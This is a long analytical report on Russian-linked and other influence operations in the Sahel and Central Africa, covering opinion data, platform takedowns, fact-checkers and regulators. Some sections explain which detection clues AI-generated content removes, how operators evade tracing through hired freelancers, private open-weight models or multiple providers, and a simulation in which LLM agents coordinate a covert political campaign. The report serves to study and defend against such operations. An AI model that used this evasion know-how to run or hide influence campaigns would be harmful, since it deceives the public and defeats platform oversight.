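| Country | Approve of Russia's leadership, 2019 | 2023 | Approve of France's leadership, 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
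| Mali | 64% | 89% | about 50% | under 20% |
| Burkina Faso | 55% | 81% | about 50% | under 20% |
| Benin | 53% | 59% | 63% | 58% |

Terren and colleagues also measured Russian "engagement" with each country by the share of foreign news articles about it that mention Russia. In Mali the share grew from about 2% in 2015 to nearly 10% in 2023. It correlates with approval of Russia, at 0.87 in Mali and 0.92 in Burkina Faso. The Africa Center listed one exposed Russian campaign in Burkina Faso in 2022 and eight in 2024. Terren and colleagues think Russian information manipulation has likely contributed to the rise in approval.

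More output may have persuaded more people, but these data can't show how many. Each correlation uses at most nine yearly values, and two series that both rise over the same years usually correlate closely. News that mentions Russia and Mali together is largely about soldiers, coups and arms deals, which can change opinion without any covert help. Approval in Mali was already 64% in 2019, two years before Wagner's fighters arrived. Fear of the juntas may also have inflated the 2023 figures.

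Benin offers a rough comparison, since it had no coup in those years and remained close to France. Approval of Russia rose by 25 points in Mali and 26 in Burkina Faso but by only 6 in Benin. The gap of about 20 points is the combined effect of everything that differed, including the coups, the failure of French counter-insurgency, the arrival of Russian forces, covert campaigns and the juntas' own media. The data don't separate the effect of the covert campaigns from the rest. In South Africa, approval of Russia stayed at around 30% between 2021 and 2023 even though Russian campaigns increased, which is a reason not to give the campaigns too much weight.

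Generative models can have contributed very little to this change. ChatGPT appeared in late November 2022, and Stop News and the other documented cases of regular AI use in the region came later. Human writers, paid journalists and open broadcasters were at work while most of the change took place. When approval is at 89%, more output can hardly raise it, although it might slow a decline.

Analysts disagree about whether the Russian effort succeeded, partly because some are judging Russia's popularity and others the security it provides. Vasyliuk (2026), in *Russia's Information Warfare in Africa*, calls the Sahel possibly one of the Kremlin's greatest recent successes, citing Russia's growing popularity. In July 2026 Joseph Siegle of the Africa Center wrote that "Russia's Sahel strategy is collapsing", as ADF Magazine reports in an article on the failure of Russian mercenaries to provide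 security. De Rita (2026), in *The Sahel*, notes that Russian-style narratives coincide with political ruptures in the region but that any causal role "remains undocumented".

### Taking credit for coups and contracts

The Company's staff made much bolder claims in its files, writing that they had helped to bring about the Alliance of Sahel States (AES), drafted Mali's new mining code and pushed Niger into cancelling a uranium licence held by the French firm Orano. Africa Confidential's *Propaganda swamps social media but Moscow fails to sway the juntas* (2026) checked these claims against the accounts of unnamed analysts and judged them "false or wildly exaggerated".

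It reports that the three juntas formed the AES on their own, in response to pressure from the West African bloc Ecowas, and borrowed from an earlier security alliance, the G5 Sahel. A Malian mining expert, Mamou Touré, wrote the main changes to the mining code in 2022. Before soldiers overthrew him, Niger's president, Mohamed Bazoum, had been thinking about cancelling Orano's licence because reports suggested that the uranium deposit was less important than people had believed. Rumours on social media may have made the cancellation more popular, but they can't have given the government the idea.

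Some audience figures also look doubtful. Before Namibia's 2024 election, the Company circulated a forged British letter to suggest that Britain was secretly financing the opposition in return for oil benefits. Peruchon and Layan report the Company's own estimate that the story reached 1.7 million people on social media, which would be more than half of Namibia's roughly three million inhabitants. The estimate probably counts views, or the combined followers of every page that carried the story. The letter prompted an official denial, which is better evidence that it spread beyond the Company's own accounts.

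American officials and researchers have given the most attention to Niger, whose junta ordered out US troops in 2024 and took in Russian ones. FDD argues that Russian information operations made the American withdrawal easier by exploiting existing weaknesses. It cites General Michael Langley, then head of US Africa Command, who warned in June 2024 that Russian disinformation was eroding American and French credibility, and says both countries withdrew within months. The order of events doesn't support this well. French troops left Niger in 2023, the junta ended its military agreement with Washington in March 2024, and the first 100 men of Africa Corps landed that April, all before Langley's warning.

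The junta also had reasons of its own, which would have existed without fake accounts. When it ended the agreement, it accused a visiting American delegation of condescension and of trying to dictate its choice of partners. Washington had cut aid after the coup, and the American presence had done little to protect the new rulers, who feared mainly for their own position. Africa Confidential's analysts say that General Abdourahamane Tiani seized power because he and his colleagues felt threatened by Bazoum's promise to allow corruption cases from the previous presidency. Analysts at the Combating Terrorism Center, at the US military academy, say that Moscow became the security partner because it was willing to accommodate its partners' wishes.

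The Company's staff depended on the SVR for money, so they had an interest in claiming credit for the expulsion. According to FDD, the files include recommendations for official decorations, which show that the staff's managers valued the work or wanted to appear to. American officials also have some interest in crediting the Company, because it is easier to blame the expulsion on Russian disinformation than on a failed relationship. Russian messaging probably did make the decision more popular with Nigeriens, and perhaps harder to reverse. But the junta didn't need persuading, and later events in Mali suggest that Moscow could not direct its allies. In February 2026 a senior American official visited Bamako, and in March Washington lifted sanctions on three of Mali's military leaders, including Sadio Camara, the junta's strongest supporter of Russia. Africa Confidential notes that this was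 the opposite of the anti-American front that the Company had planned.

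## How networks are found and removed, and which clues generative models take away

The most direct response to an influence operation is to find its accounts and remove them. An investigation usually starts from one lead, such as an odd page or a tip from another company. Investigators look for features that the suspect account shares with others, follow those links to more accounts, and then decide whether the people behind the group are hiding who they are. The links can come from content (what the accounts publish), behaviour (when and where they publish it and whom they promote), or infrastructure (such as logins, payments, contact details and web domains). Generative models mostly affect the clues in the content.

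### What gave the 2020 networks away

The rival networks in the Central African Republic left clues in their photographs and text. Many of their personas used stolen photographs, which anyone can check with a reverse image search. Graphika traced the picture of Lara Fereiera, a Russian persona, to a photographer's Instagram post with more than 55,000 likes. A French-linked page called Paris Clay used photographs of a Czech fitness coach. Copied text was just as easy to check. One Al Jazeera article reappeared a week later on Live Report, a supposed South African news site on the Russian side.

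The accounts' behaviour also connected them. The Russian network created its assets in batches, whereas ordinary users join at scattered times. Nearly all its Central African assets dated from January to March 2020, its three South African pages from November 2018, and its eight supposedly Cameroonian accounts from July 2020. French-linked accounts shared the same post in local groups up to 31 times, and other fake accounts sometimes boosted it afterwards.

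The infrastructure clues were harder to find. Facebook displays the countries of a page's administrators, and the administrators of "Touche pas ma Centrafrique" ("Don't touch my Central African Republic") were all in Egypt and South Africa. Live Report and another supposed news site had web addresses registered four seconds apart. The file data of a logo used by a fake far-right American outlet linked to the Internet Research Agency included the name "Centrfrik-Infos". A Central African page had the same name, and its email address led to three more pages and three personas.

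In October 2020 a Russian persona posted screenshots to debunk a rumour about Russian cash and accidentally left a clue to its operator. The timestamp read "3ч", a Cyrillic abbreviation for "3 hours". Other languages also use Cyrillic, so the timestamp suggests a Russian operator but doesn't prove it. Graphika likewise says that any one of its clues to Prigozhin's involvement could be a coincidence.

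### Which clues generated content removes

| Clue | Effect of generated content |
|---|---|
| Stolen photographs | Mostly removes it, because a generated face has no earlier copy to find |
| Copied or repeated text | Weakens it, because a model can word each post differently |
| Language errors | Weakens it in languages that models write well |
| Creation dates and posting rhythm | Leaves it intact while people run the accounts |
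| Shared targets and mutual promotion | Leaves it intact |
| Administrator locations, logins, payments | Leaves it intact |
| Visual flaws and leaked instructions | Adds it, though better models and more careful operators reduce it |
| An AI company's own records | Adds it, if the operator uses that company's service |

Graphika recognised the two generated faces of 2020 partly because the image generators of the time put the eyes in the same place in every picture. When its analysts laid the two portraits over five known synthetic faces, the eyes lined up. That check worked on one type of generator. Operators can now produce several pictures and videos of the same invented person, but Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, found that forensic analysis could still identify most of the generated videos it reviewed. Few newsrooms in the Sahel have a forensic laboratory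 to do this kind of analysis.

Language errors still appear because operators don't use a model for everything. An article on the International Burke Institute's website, not written by OpenAI's models, called Germany's former governing parties "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call it the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". A Telegram channel in the same case posed as an American outlet and offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". In French-speaking Africa, errors were a weak clue even before ChatGPT, because local people wrote most of the posts for the Russian network of 2020.

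Varied wording doesn't hide coordination if the operators are careless elsewhere. Meta's August report describes a pro-Ukrainian network, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, that used language models to write unique articles for its invented news sites. But one group of its accounts posted identical messages at nearly the same time.

The loss of content clues matters most to people outside the platforms, because generated content removes much of what they can check, while the platforms keep nearly all of their own evidence. A journalist in Bangui can search for a photograph, compare two articles or notice strange French. Facebook may also show when a page was created and where its administrators are, but not which device they used or who paid for the advertisements.

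Meta is confident in that evidence. It wrote in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025) that it had yet to see AI bring a "step change" in anyone's ability to evade detection, and it held the same view in August 2026. Its record covers only the networks it caught, but the argument is still a good one, because a program that writes posts does not by itself open accounts, log in or buy advertisements.

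### Hiring local people removes other clues

Freelancers have probably done more than AI to hide the infrastructure behind Russian operations in Africa. Meta's December 2025 report describes social media managers in Mali, Burkina Faso, Gabon, Nigeria and other countries who set up pages posing as local news outlets, probably on behalf of people in Russia. Some advertised their services on the freelance site Upwork. They had real profiles, local connections and established accounts, so a login from Bamako looked normal. Meta found no evidence that most of them knew who was ultimately paying.

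Investigators linked the freelancers because they ran the same or slightly altered advertisements, often within two days of each other, and misspelled the same sensitive words in the same ways. Meta concluded that somebody was probably sending them instructions outside its platforms. The matching advertisements would have been a weaker clue if each freelancer had received a separately worded text. Generated content could therefore hinder detection more when combined with hired locals than when used alone.

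Locations can also mislead. Meta's August 2026 report includes a network run from France and Spain for audiences in Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso and several other countries. Its pages promoted military cooperation between Moscow and the Sahel, and it used the same advertising material as known Russian operations at the same time. Meta concluded that foreign freelancers were running it, probably for Russians who wanted to hide its origin. On location alone, it could have been mistaken for a successor to the French-linked network of 2020.

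### A simulation of agents that coordinate themselves

Behaviour remains a good clue as long as people decide what the accounts do. If AI agents ran the accounts, a model would choose the timing and the targets as well as the words. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents behave in a simulated network modelled on X.

Each run had 50 accounts, all driven by the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of them had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start, but no instructions on how to coordinate. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of these favoured the campaign's politics while half opposed them. Over 50 rounds, the accounts saw a feed of one another's posts and could post, comment, re-share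 or follow.

The researchers ran three versions of the experiment, three times each. In the first, the ten agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and suggest tactics, and another agent condensed the suggestions into a shared plan. The researchers compared the meaning of posts by turning each one into a list of numbers and scoring how closely two lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. They used a similar score to measure how much two accounts re-shared the same posts.

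| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what two accounts re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Campaign accounts' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Re-shares by ordinary accounts, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Coordination was measurable whether the agents only shared a goal, also knew their teammates' names, or planned together, and it was easier to measure when they were more organised. Agents that planned together got 59% more re-shares from ordinary accounts than agents that only shared a goal, but they also overlapped more in what they re-shared, which is one of the signals researchers use to find real operations. Knowing their teammates' names produced most of the effect of planning together. Even agents that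 didn't know one another wrote very similar posts, presumably because they had the same model and instructions.

This is only partly encouraging for defenders. Orlando and colleagues measured coordination among ten accounts they had already identified and did not test whether a detector could find them. The agents had no instruction to avoid notice. The ordinary accounts ran on the same model, so they are a poor stand-in for real people. Supporters of a genuine campaign also repeat slogans and share one another's posts, so they might score nearly as high as the ten agents. The researchers acknowledge the small scale, the single model and the few repetitions.

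### Why a good detector is mostly wrong

The simulated campaign controlled a fifth of all accounts. On a real platform the share is far smaller, so most of a detector's alarms are false, as in the example of the Bambara posts. This happens even with a better detector and a larger operation. Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts come from an operation, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 950 of the operation's 1,000 posts and 4,950 of the 99,000 ordinary ones, so only about 16% of its 5,900 flags are right.

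In general, if *p* is the share of posts that come from an operation, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of ordinary posts that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Reducing false alarms makes a detector's flags more reliable far more effectively than catching more of the operation's posts, because there are so many more ordinary posts to flag by mistake. If the detector caught all 1,000 of the operation's posts, only 17% of the posts it flagged would come from the operation. If its false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1% instead, that share would be 49%.

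Requiring a second test with the same error rates to agree before anyone acts would help more. It would leave about 900 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 78% of flags would be right. The two tests have to be independent, and similar wording and similar timing are not, because a genuine protest produces both.

Detectors of machine-written text are also less useful for finding operations because many ordinary people now write with AI. Suppose an operation generates all of its 1,000 posts with AI, and one in ten of 99,000 ordinary posts is also machine-written. A perfect detector of AI text would flag the 1,000 operation posts and 9,900 ordinary ones, so only about 9% of the flagged posts would come from the operation. As more people write with AI, the use of a model becomes weaker evidence of who sent a post.

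Acting on false alarms would silence ordinary users. In December 2025 Meta changed its rules so that uninvolved groups and pages that an operation targets or takes over can stay online.

Investigators get around the base-rate problem by starting from a lead, such as an email address used by a known fake account. If half of the accounts sharing that address belong to the same operation, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would be right about 95% of the time among them. The quality of the lead therefore matters more than the quality of the detector, so tips from other companies are valuable.

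### How leads pass between companies

When one company passes on a lead, the other investigates it with its own data before acting. OpenAI gave Meta information about the Burke Institute, and Meta then found and removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts. Meta gave OpenAI the lead in the case OpenAI named No Bell. Governments also contribute: Meta credits a public report by the French agency VIGINUM with helping its investigation of the freelancers. Meta also publishes technical indicators of removed networks, which other defenders can search for in their own data.

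An AI company can supply evidence that no platform has. One of the Burke Institute's operators used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of their activity. Readers would have had little reason to connect the channels, but OpenAI could link them because the same user was working on them. The operators used VPNs to hide their location but wrote their prompts in Russian.

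An operator who runs an open-weight model privately, as the Russian network CopyCop does, leaves no usage records with an AI company and has no account to ban. Investigators then lose clues to the operators' working language, their unpublished plans and the links between seemingly unrelated assets. Without ChatGPT's records, for example, OpenAI would not have known about Rybar's proposals for African campaigns.

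Operators create a milder version of the problem when they spread their work over several companies' models. Meta's December 2025 report notes that each developer then sees only a fragment, which may look like ordinary office work, and suggests that harmful activity may be easier to recognise where the finished posts appear. Platforms would still have their own evidence even if every operator switched to private models.

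The immediate loss for detecting operations in Africa might be modest. Meta's last three threat reports describe nine networks aimed at least partly at African audiences, and Meta doesn't credit an AI company's lead for any of them, although it doesn't always explain how it found a network. But the public would know less about how operators plan and whom they hope to sell to.

### What removal achieves

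Operators often come back after a takedown. The Russian network in the Central African Republic rebuilt within two to five months of its removal in 2019. The freelancers in Meta's December 2025 report returned repeatedly, often with fake accounts and pages similar to the old ones. When Meta removed one manager, the sponsors quickly hired another. Meta's August 2026 report says that disruption displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them".

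Removal can still lower the quality of an operation. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in March, describes an Iranian network that Meta removed from Instagram. The network's first version had carefully built personas, including a supposed American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, each with several AI-generated portraits. When the operators came back, they opened accounts quickly, hardly developed the personas and mostly just posted comments. Portraits were as easy to generate as before, so something else about the personas must have been hard to replace. It was most likely the accounts' history, since a model can write a life story in seconds but can't give a new account two years of past activity. This is only one case, and Meta was assessing its own work.

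Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for imitating news websites, shows both effects on a larger scale. Its daily activity on Meta's platforms stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month, then resumed with the same methods and a new target, Hungary. Meanwhile, organisations behind it started smaller campaigns. One of these, run by the state-linked Russian organisation ANO Dialog with a public relations firm, targeted several African countries as well as Moldova, Ukraine and the United States. It used loaded opinion polls and advertised the results as trustworthy statistics.

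Stop News, the Russian operation with fake African news sites, also returned after its exposure, though with far fewer AI-generated images. The operators may have cut back only the AI content that readers notice most easily, since they were still using ChatGPT to produce scripts and translations in 2025.

Removing one network still leaves room for others. By mid-2023, the research group Reset had found 53 Facebook pages that had been spreading French-language videos supporting Russia's war in Ukraine, according to The Intercept's *A Pro-Putin Facebook Network Is Pumping French-Language Propaganda Into Africa*. The pages had 4.3 million followers in total, counting people once for each page they followed. Many of the videos came from Ebene Media, an outlet in Cameroon. The pages often changed their names and reposted one another's content, and a few shared contact details. Many went silent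 for weeks at a time. Some attracted followers with jokes and memes before turning to the war.

Outsiders could see these behavioural clues but could not tell from them who was responsible. A man who managed one page told The Intercept that he had lost his contract with Ebene Media's television pages and stopped sharing their videos, so at least one page manager may have been paid. Kevin Limonier, a geographer who studies Russian influence, thought the network could be centrally run or the work of "entrepreneurs of influence", who act on their own in the hope of a reward from Moscow. The Intercept also reported that Meta had cut its staff that year, including most of a 50-person engineering team that worked on misinformation, which left fewer people to follow up such clues.

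### What Meta publishes about Africa

The table lists the nine networks. The follower figures count accounts that followed at least one of a network's pages, in any country.

| Report | Who ran it, according to Meta | African audiences | Page followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Local freelancers, probably for people in Russia | Many countries south of the Sahara | 621,400 | $107,300 |
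| December 2025 | A freelancer in Cameroon, probably for staff of RT, a Russian state broadcaster | Many countries south of the Sahara | 20,800 | None reported |
| March 2026 | People in Russia | Angola, Ghana, Kenya, South Africa | 30,000 | $7,000 |
| March 2026 | Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator | Several countries, among about 20 worldwide | 238,000 | $49,000 |
| August 2026 | Freelancers in France and Spain, probably for Russians | Mali, Burkina Faso, Chad, Senegal, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo | 184,200 | $21,400 |
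| August 2026 | People in Russia, some with suspected ties to the Internet Research Agency | Central African Republic, Libya | 64,600 | $27,600 |
| August 2026 | ANO Dialog and a Russian public relations firm | Several countries | 8,000 | No total given |
| August 2026 | A firm or group in Israel, probably for several clients | Togo, Gabon, Angola | 32,500 | $100 |
| August 2026 | People in Iran | Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Sudan | 12,800 | None reported |

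Seven of the nine networks have a Russian or probably Russian sponsor. The freelancers' network in the first row had the largest following and spent the most on advertisements, but it relied on real local people, and Meta does not indicate that generative AI was important to it.

Meta now publishes such findings less often. According to its list of reports, it replaced announcements of single removals and roughly monthly summaries with quarterly reports in April 2022. It published a report in May 2025 and the next in December, and it now publishes twice a year. The newer reports also cover scams, drug cartels, terrorist groups and spyware, so most influence networks get only a paragraph or two. In its account of the network that posted about the Central African Republic, Meta describes the message there in one sentence, stating that the network promoted the incumbent government.

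In 2020, researchers who received removed material from Facebook published detailed studies with screenshots and page names. Meta still shares such material through an archive, but only with researchers it has vetted. OpenAI's reports explain more about how operators work but less about the scale of their operations. In its account of the Burke Institute, OpenAI says it banned "a cluster" of accounts but doesn't give a number.

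The titles of the reports can also mislead. The report labelled "First Half 2026" covers influence networks that Meta removed in the last three months of 2025. It came out on 11 March, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), so people who had followed the fake news pages in Ghana or Angola waited between ten weeks and more than five months for Meta's explanation. In December 2020, by contrast, Central Africans could read about the fake pages twelve days before they voted.

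## Fact-checkers and regulators in the region, and what works without them

People who followed a fake news page in Ghana or Angola could wait months for Meta to explain its removal. To learn sooner that a story is false, they need a local fact-checker, or a regulator that can make a radio station correct it. The Sahel and Central Africa have more of these checks than is commonly thought, but they are limited. Small teams check rumours in the Central African Republic, Mali, Burkina Faso and, to a lesser extent, Niger, though Malian fact-checkers mostly leave their own government's claims alone. Regulators in the three Sahelian countries use their powers often, but mostly to punish journalists.

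### Who checks, and in which languages

*An Exploratory Study of Fact-Checking Practices in Conflict and Authoritarian Contexts* (Badji, Orgeret and Mutsvairo, 2024) identified seven fact-checking organisations in Mali in October 2022. Bloggers' associations ran two of them and small news sites ran two more. The others were a radio studio, a mobile app and Sahel Check, which was inactive by July 2023. Each had two to four fact-checkers, some of them freelancers paid per article. The six active groups therefore had between 12 and 24 people for a country of more than 20 million. The Company, the Russian network whose documents leaked, had 98 staff by May 2024, though they dealt with many countries.

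All the Malian groups published in French, which many Malians can't read. Some also translated their work into Bambara, Fulfulde, Songhay and Tamasheq and shared it as audio or video, and at least one had community radio stations translate and broadcast it. *Contenu de fact-checking en langue locale* (Kutemba, 2024) reports that people surveyed by Benbere, one of the bloggers' groups, preferred voice messages and videos in local languages. La Voix de Mopti, a news site with its own fact-checking section, sends podcasts in two languages to WhatsApp groups, and some of the groups' administrators help it find rumours.

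The main fact-checking group in Burkina Faso is Fasocheck, an association of journalists. It makes short radio items in Mooré, Fulfulde, Dioula and Gulmancema for partner stations. It also produces a weekly fact-checking programme, "Yafa Vesgo", with Studio Yafa, according to Fondation Hirondelle's *Journalism as Close as Possible to People and Reality*. Fondation Hirondelle, a Swiss organisation, founded radio studios in all four countries. Its undated page *Studio Yafa* lists a team of 30 journalists, translators and technicians, who mostly work on ordinary programming. Fasocheck also trains community radio staff in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, and DW Akademie, the training arm of Germany's international broadcaster, supports the group.

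The Central African Republic has the largest newsroom of the four. Fondation Hirondelle's *Radio Ndeke Luka* (2026) describes a station with about 100 staff that broadcasts in French and Sango and has a team dedicated to fact-checking and media education. It had 3.2 million regular listeners in 2024, well over half of a population of about 5.5 million. Its 2025 budget was 2.6 million Swiss francs, or roughly $3 million, and its funders included the European Union, Switzerland and UNICEF. The Company spent nearly $100,000 in the country in May 2024, a rate of about $1.2 million a year. The country's most popular station therefore has more money than this one Russian network, but it also has to fill 24 hours a day, and the Company is not Russia's only channel. A smaller group, Centrafrique Check, broadcasts its corrections on the radio in Sango.

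Niger has the least fact-checking coverage. Before the 2023 coup, CDD West Africa, a research centre, described fact-checking there as "in its infancy" and mostly run by non-governmental organisations. Outsiders did much of the checking when soldiers seized power. eNCA's *Disinformation an 'easy sell' in post-coup Niger* reports that the news agency AFP debunked more than a dozen claims for and against the coup leaders. One clip that supposedly showed the deposed finance minister in tears was a 2021 video of a former justice minister. Dubawa (2026), a fact-checking organisation based in Nigeria, now has sections for Niger and Mali and another in Hausa, which many Nigeriens speak.

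### What happened to the money

Meta pays outside organisations to fact-check posts and labels those they find false. In January 2025 it announced the end of this programme in the United States but kept it elsewhere. The effect on fact-checkers worldwide was still large. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries that have signed the network's code of principles. The average share of their revenue that came from Meta fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and the share from TikTok fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. In 2025, 38.3% of the organisations cut full-time staff, and 76% described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis.

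The Malian groups had little direct income from Meta to lose, because Meta requires its partners to have the network's certification and none of the seven groups in Badji and colleagues' study had it. The harm is more likely to reach them through larger organisations that cover the region or train its journalists, such as Africa Check, where some Malian fact-checkers learned the work. Africa Check's Senegalese researcher Ass Momar Lo told Sovon (2025, *The impact on the African continent of Meta scrapping its fact-checking program*) that more false information could appear on the platform.

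In the United States, Meta replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, which lets users write corrections and rate one another's. Tech Policy Press' *Meta Discards Factchecking* argues that such a system favours coordinated groups, especially in countries with state-backed disinformation. Community Notes partly guards against this by publishing a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. That makes it hard for an organised group to publish a note alone, but the group could still vote against accurate notes, and there might be too few other contributors in Mooré or Zarma to outweigh it.

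The end of American aid probably mattered more than Meta's decision. According to *Reporting Unsupported* (2026), by the South African research institute SAIIA, media projects made up only a fraction of the $12.7 billion that the US aid agency USAID spent in Africa in 2024. But small newsrooms had few other donors. Internews, which has trained fact-checkers in the region, lost 95% of the $126 million it expected from the US government in 2025, according to Scientific American's *Science journalism on the ropes worldwide as U.S. aid cuts bite*. RSF reported in July 2025 that the broadcaster Voice of America had also stopped its African programmes, which more than a thousand local partners had carried.

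Before Washington's cuts, Mali's government had already banned civil society groups from taking money from French NGOs. This forced one fact-checking organisation to leave a project funded by CFI, France's media development agency, which seriously affected its work. Studio Tamani, Fondation Hirondelle's Malian studio, also cut its daily programme from three hours to one in August 2025, according to Fondation Hirondelle (2026), but still broadcasts in French, Bambara, Fulfulde, Tamasheq and Songhay.

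Most fact-checkers have survived. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects worldwide in June, about 4% fewer than a year earlier, and Africa lost only a handful in 2025. But a surviving site may publish much less than before. Emergency support is also small. Poynter's *IFCN awards $750,000 to 25 fact-checkers navigating a funding crisis* lists only two African recipients, in Nigeria and Kenya. The whole round was about what the Company budgeted for an average month in 2024.

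### What Malian fact-checkers leave alone

Most of the Malian fact-checkers who spoke to Badji and colleagues said they censored themselves on the government and the army. Some had stopped checking officials' claims for fear of reprisals and checked posts by ordinary internet users instead. One said that even when they could prove a claim false, they worried first about their safety and sometimes ignored the claim.

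Three interviewees gave a more practical explanation, that reliable sources on the army and government are hard to find. One of them added that freelancers earn more by debunking social media posts, which takes less time, and that their training had mostly covered such posts. Money and training might therefore change part of the pattern, but contradicting a general would still be unsafe.

The problem seems to extend well beyond fact-checkers. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which about 68% of Malian journalists and media professionals worried about censorship or censored themselves, particularly on security and justice. The figure combines fear with behaviour, so the share who actually held back a story could be much lower. The survey also used quotas instead of a random sample, and some respondents may have been afraid to answer honestly.

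The subjects that journalists avoid matter more to influence operations than the number of fact-checkers. A Malian fact-checker can safely expose a fake video that attacks the junta, but exposing a fake video of the army retaking Kidal is much riskier because it means reporting that the army did not retake the town. Most Russian-linked operations in the region support the government in power, so they benefit when journalists are too afraid to correct them.

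### What the regulators do

Media regulators in French-speaking Africa license broadcasters and can suspend them. *The information frontline*, by the International Press Institute, a press-freedom organisation, describes how the juntas in Burkina Faso, Niger and Mali brought their regulators under control. In Burkina Faso, members of the Higher Council for Communication used to elect its president, but the head of state now makes the appointment. Niger replaced its regulator in September 2025 with a state-controlled body, the National Communication Observatory. Mali kept its High Authority for Communication, which in April 2024 told all media to stop covering political parties' activities. Mali's government raised media licence fees tenfold in February 2025.

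The table shows the main measures against foreign outlets listed by IPI, CPJ's *Niger suspends 9 French media outlets for alleged public order threat* (2026), and DW. A dash means they list none.

| Outlet | Mali | Burkina Faso | Niger |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFI and France 24 | Suspension in 2022 | Suspension of RFI in December 2022 and France 24 in March 2023 | Block after the 2023 coup; new suspension in May 2026 |
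| TV5Monde | Three months in 2024; indefinite from May 2025 | Suspension in May 2026 | Suspension in May 2026 |
| LCI and TF1 | Two months for LCI in 2024; block on both after their coverage of the 2025 fuel blockade | Suspension of LCI in July 2023 | Suspension of TF1 Info in May 2026 |
| *Jeune Afrique* | Sales ban in January 2026 | Block in 2023 | Suspension in May 2026 |
| BBC | – | Indefinite block in April 2024 | Three months from December 2024 |
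| AFP | – | – | Suspension in May 2026 |

The juntas have an argument for some of these bans. The French state owns RFI and France 24, and the European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in 2022. Coulibaly (2025), a Malian study, finds that a large part of the population sees the French press as a tool of neocolonial domination. But the bans usually followed particular stories. Mali suspended TV5Monde in 2024 after a report on civilian deaths in drone strikes. Burkina Faso blocked the BBC, Deutsche Welle, *The Guardian* and *Le Monde*, none of which the French state owns, after they covered a Human Rights Watch report that accused the country's army of mass killings.

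The bans also hit organisations that had corrected lies about the juntas. AFP had debunked claims both for and against Niger's coup leaders. RFI and France 24 published their investigation of Scoop Africa, the network that faked television reports to embarrass the Sahelian governments, a few months before Niger's new regulator suspended them and AFP. In Mali, the authorities restricted foreign channels after the attacks of April 2026 and refused invitations to appear on them. An editorial in Journal du Mali's *Presse et numérique sous surveillance* (2026) calls this a sovereign decision but argues that it limits the country's ability to present its own version of events.

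Governments in the region punish individual journalists too. In May 2025 Niger arrested three journalists from the Agadez station Sahara FM after it reported that the authorities had ended their cooperation with Russian paramilitaries. The government later released one and charged the others with undermining national defence. Mali's cybercrime law allows sentences of up to ten years. Burkina Faso has forcibly conscripted at least seven journalists, and the fate of two of them was still unknown when IPI published its report.

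The Central African Republic has a regulator, the High Council for Communication, and its media are less closed than those of the juntas. Radio Ndeke Luka still broadcasts across the country. But the communication minister is also the government's spokesman, according to State Media Monitor's *Central African Republic (CAR)* (2026), and the state has a television channel, a radio station and a news agency. Touadéra's government has little reason to act against Russian-linked media that support him.

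### When the regulator's government spreads the lies

Unlike a fact-checker, a regulator can make a station correct a false report or take the station off the air. These powers help against an influence operation only if the regulator is willing to rule against the operation's sponsor. If someone in Burkina Faso complained to the Higher Council for Communication about the rumour that RSF linked to the defence minister's phone number, the council would have to decide whether to rule against a member of Traoré's government. The council's president owes the post to Traoré.

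Fact-checkers routinely question official claims, and in two cases regulators and courts punished people who did so. In November 2024 a guest on the Malian channel Joliba TV called Burkina Faso's latest alleged coup plot a fabrication. Burkina Faso's regulator complained, and Mali suspended the channel for six months. On 2 February 2026, the newspaper L'Alternance (2026) reported on its front page that Niger's ruler, General Tiani, had been overcome by emotion when he blamed the presidents of France, Côte d'Ivoire and Benin for an attack on Niamey airport. In March a Malian court sentenced the paper's editor, Youssouf Sissoko, to two years in prison for criticising Tiani, according to IPI.

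A government can also make its propaganda seem more credible by presenting it as fact-checking. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that Ethiopia's government has adopted the language of fact-checking in this way. The French-linked "anti fake news" group of 2019 did something similar with 34 members, but a state can back its claims with broadcasters and police. A law that let an official body label information false would give legal force to that body's mistakes and lies.

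### Outside investigators who left, and those who remain

Much of what the public knows about these operations came from foreign researchers, and some of the most important organisations and tools behind that research have been closed or cut back. In mid-2024 Stanford University scaled back the Stanford Internet Observatory, whose researchers had studied the networks Facebook removed in 2019, 2020 and 2021. That August, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists search and compare public Facebook posts. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center, which in February 2024 had accused African Initiative of spreading disinformation about health programmes in Africa, closed that December after Congress did not renew its mandate. The department shut the successor office in April 2025. Logically Facts, a commercial fact-checker based in Ireland, closed in 2025 after losing its income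 from Meta and TikTok.

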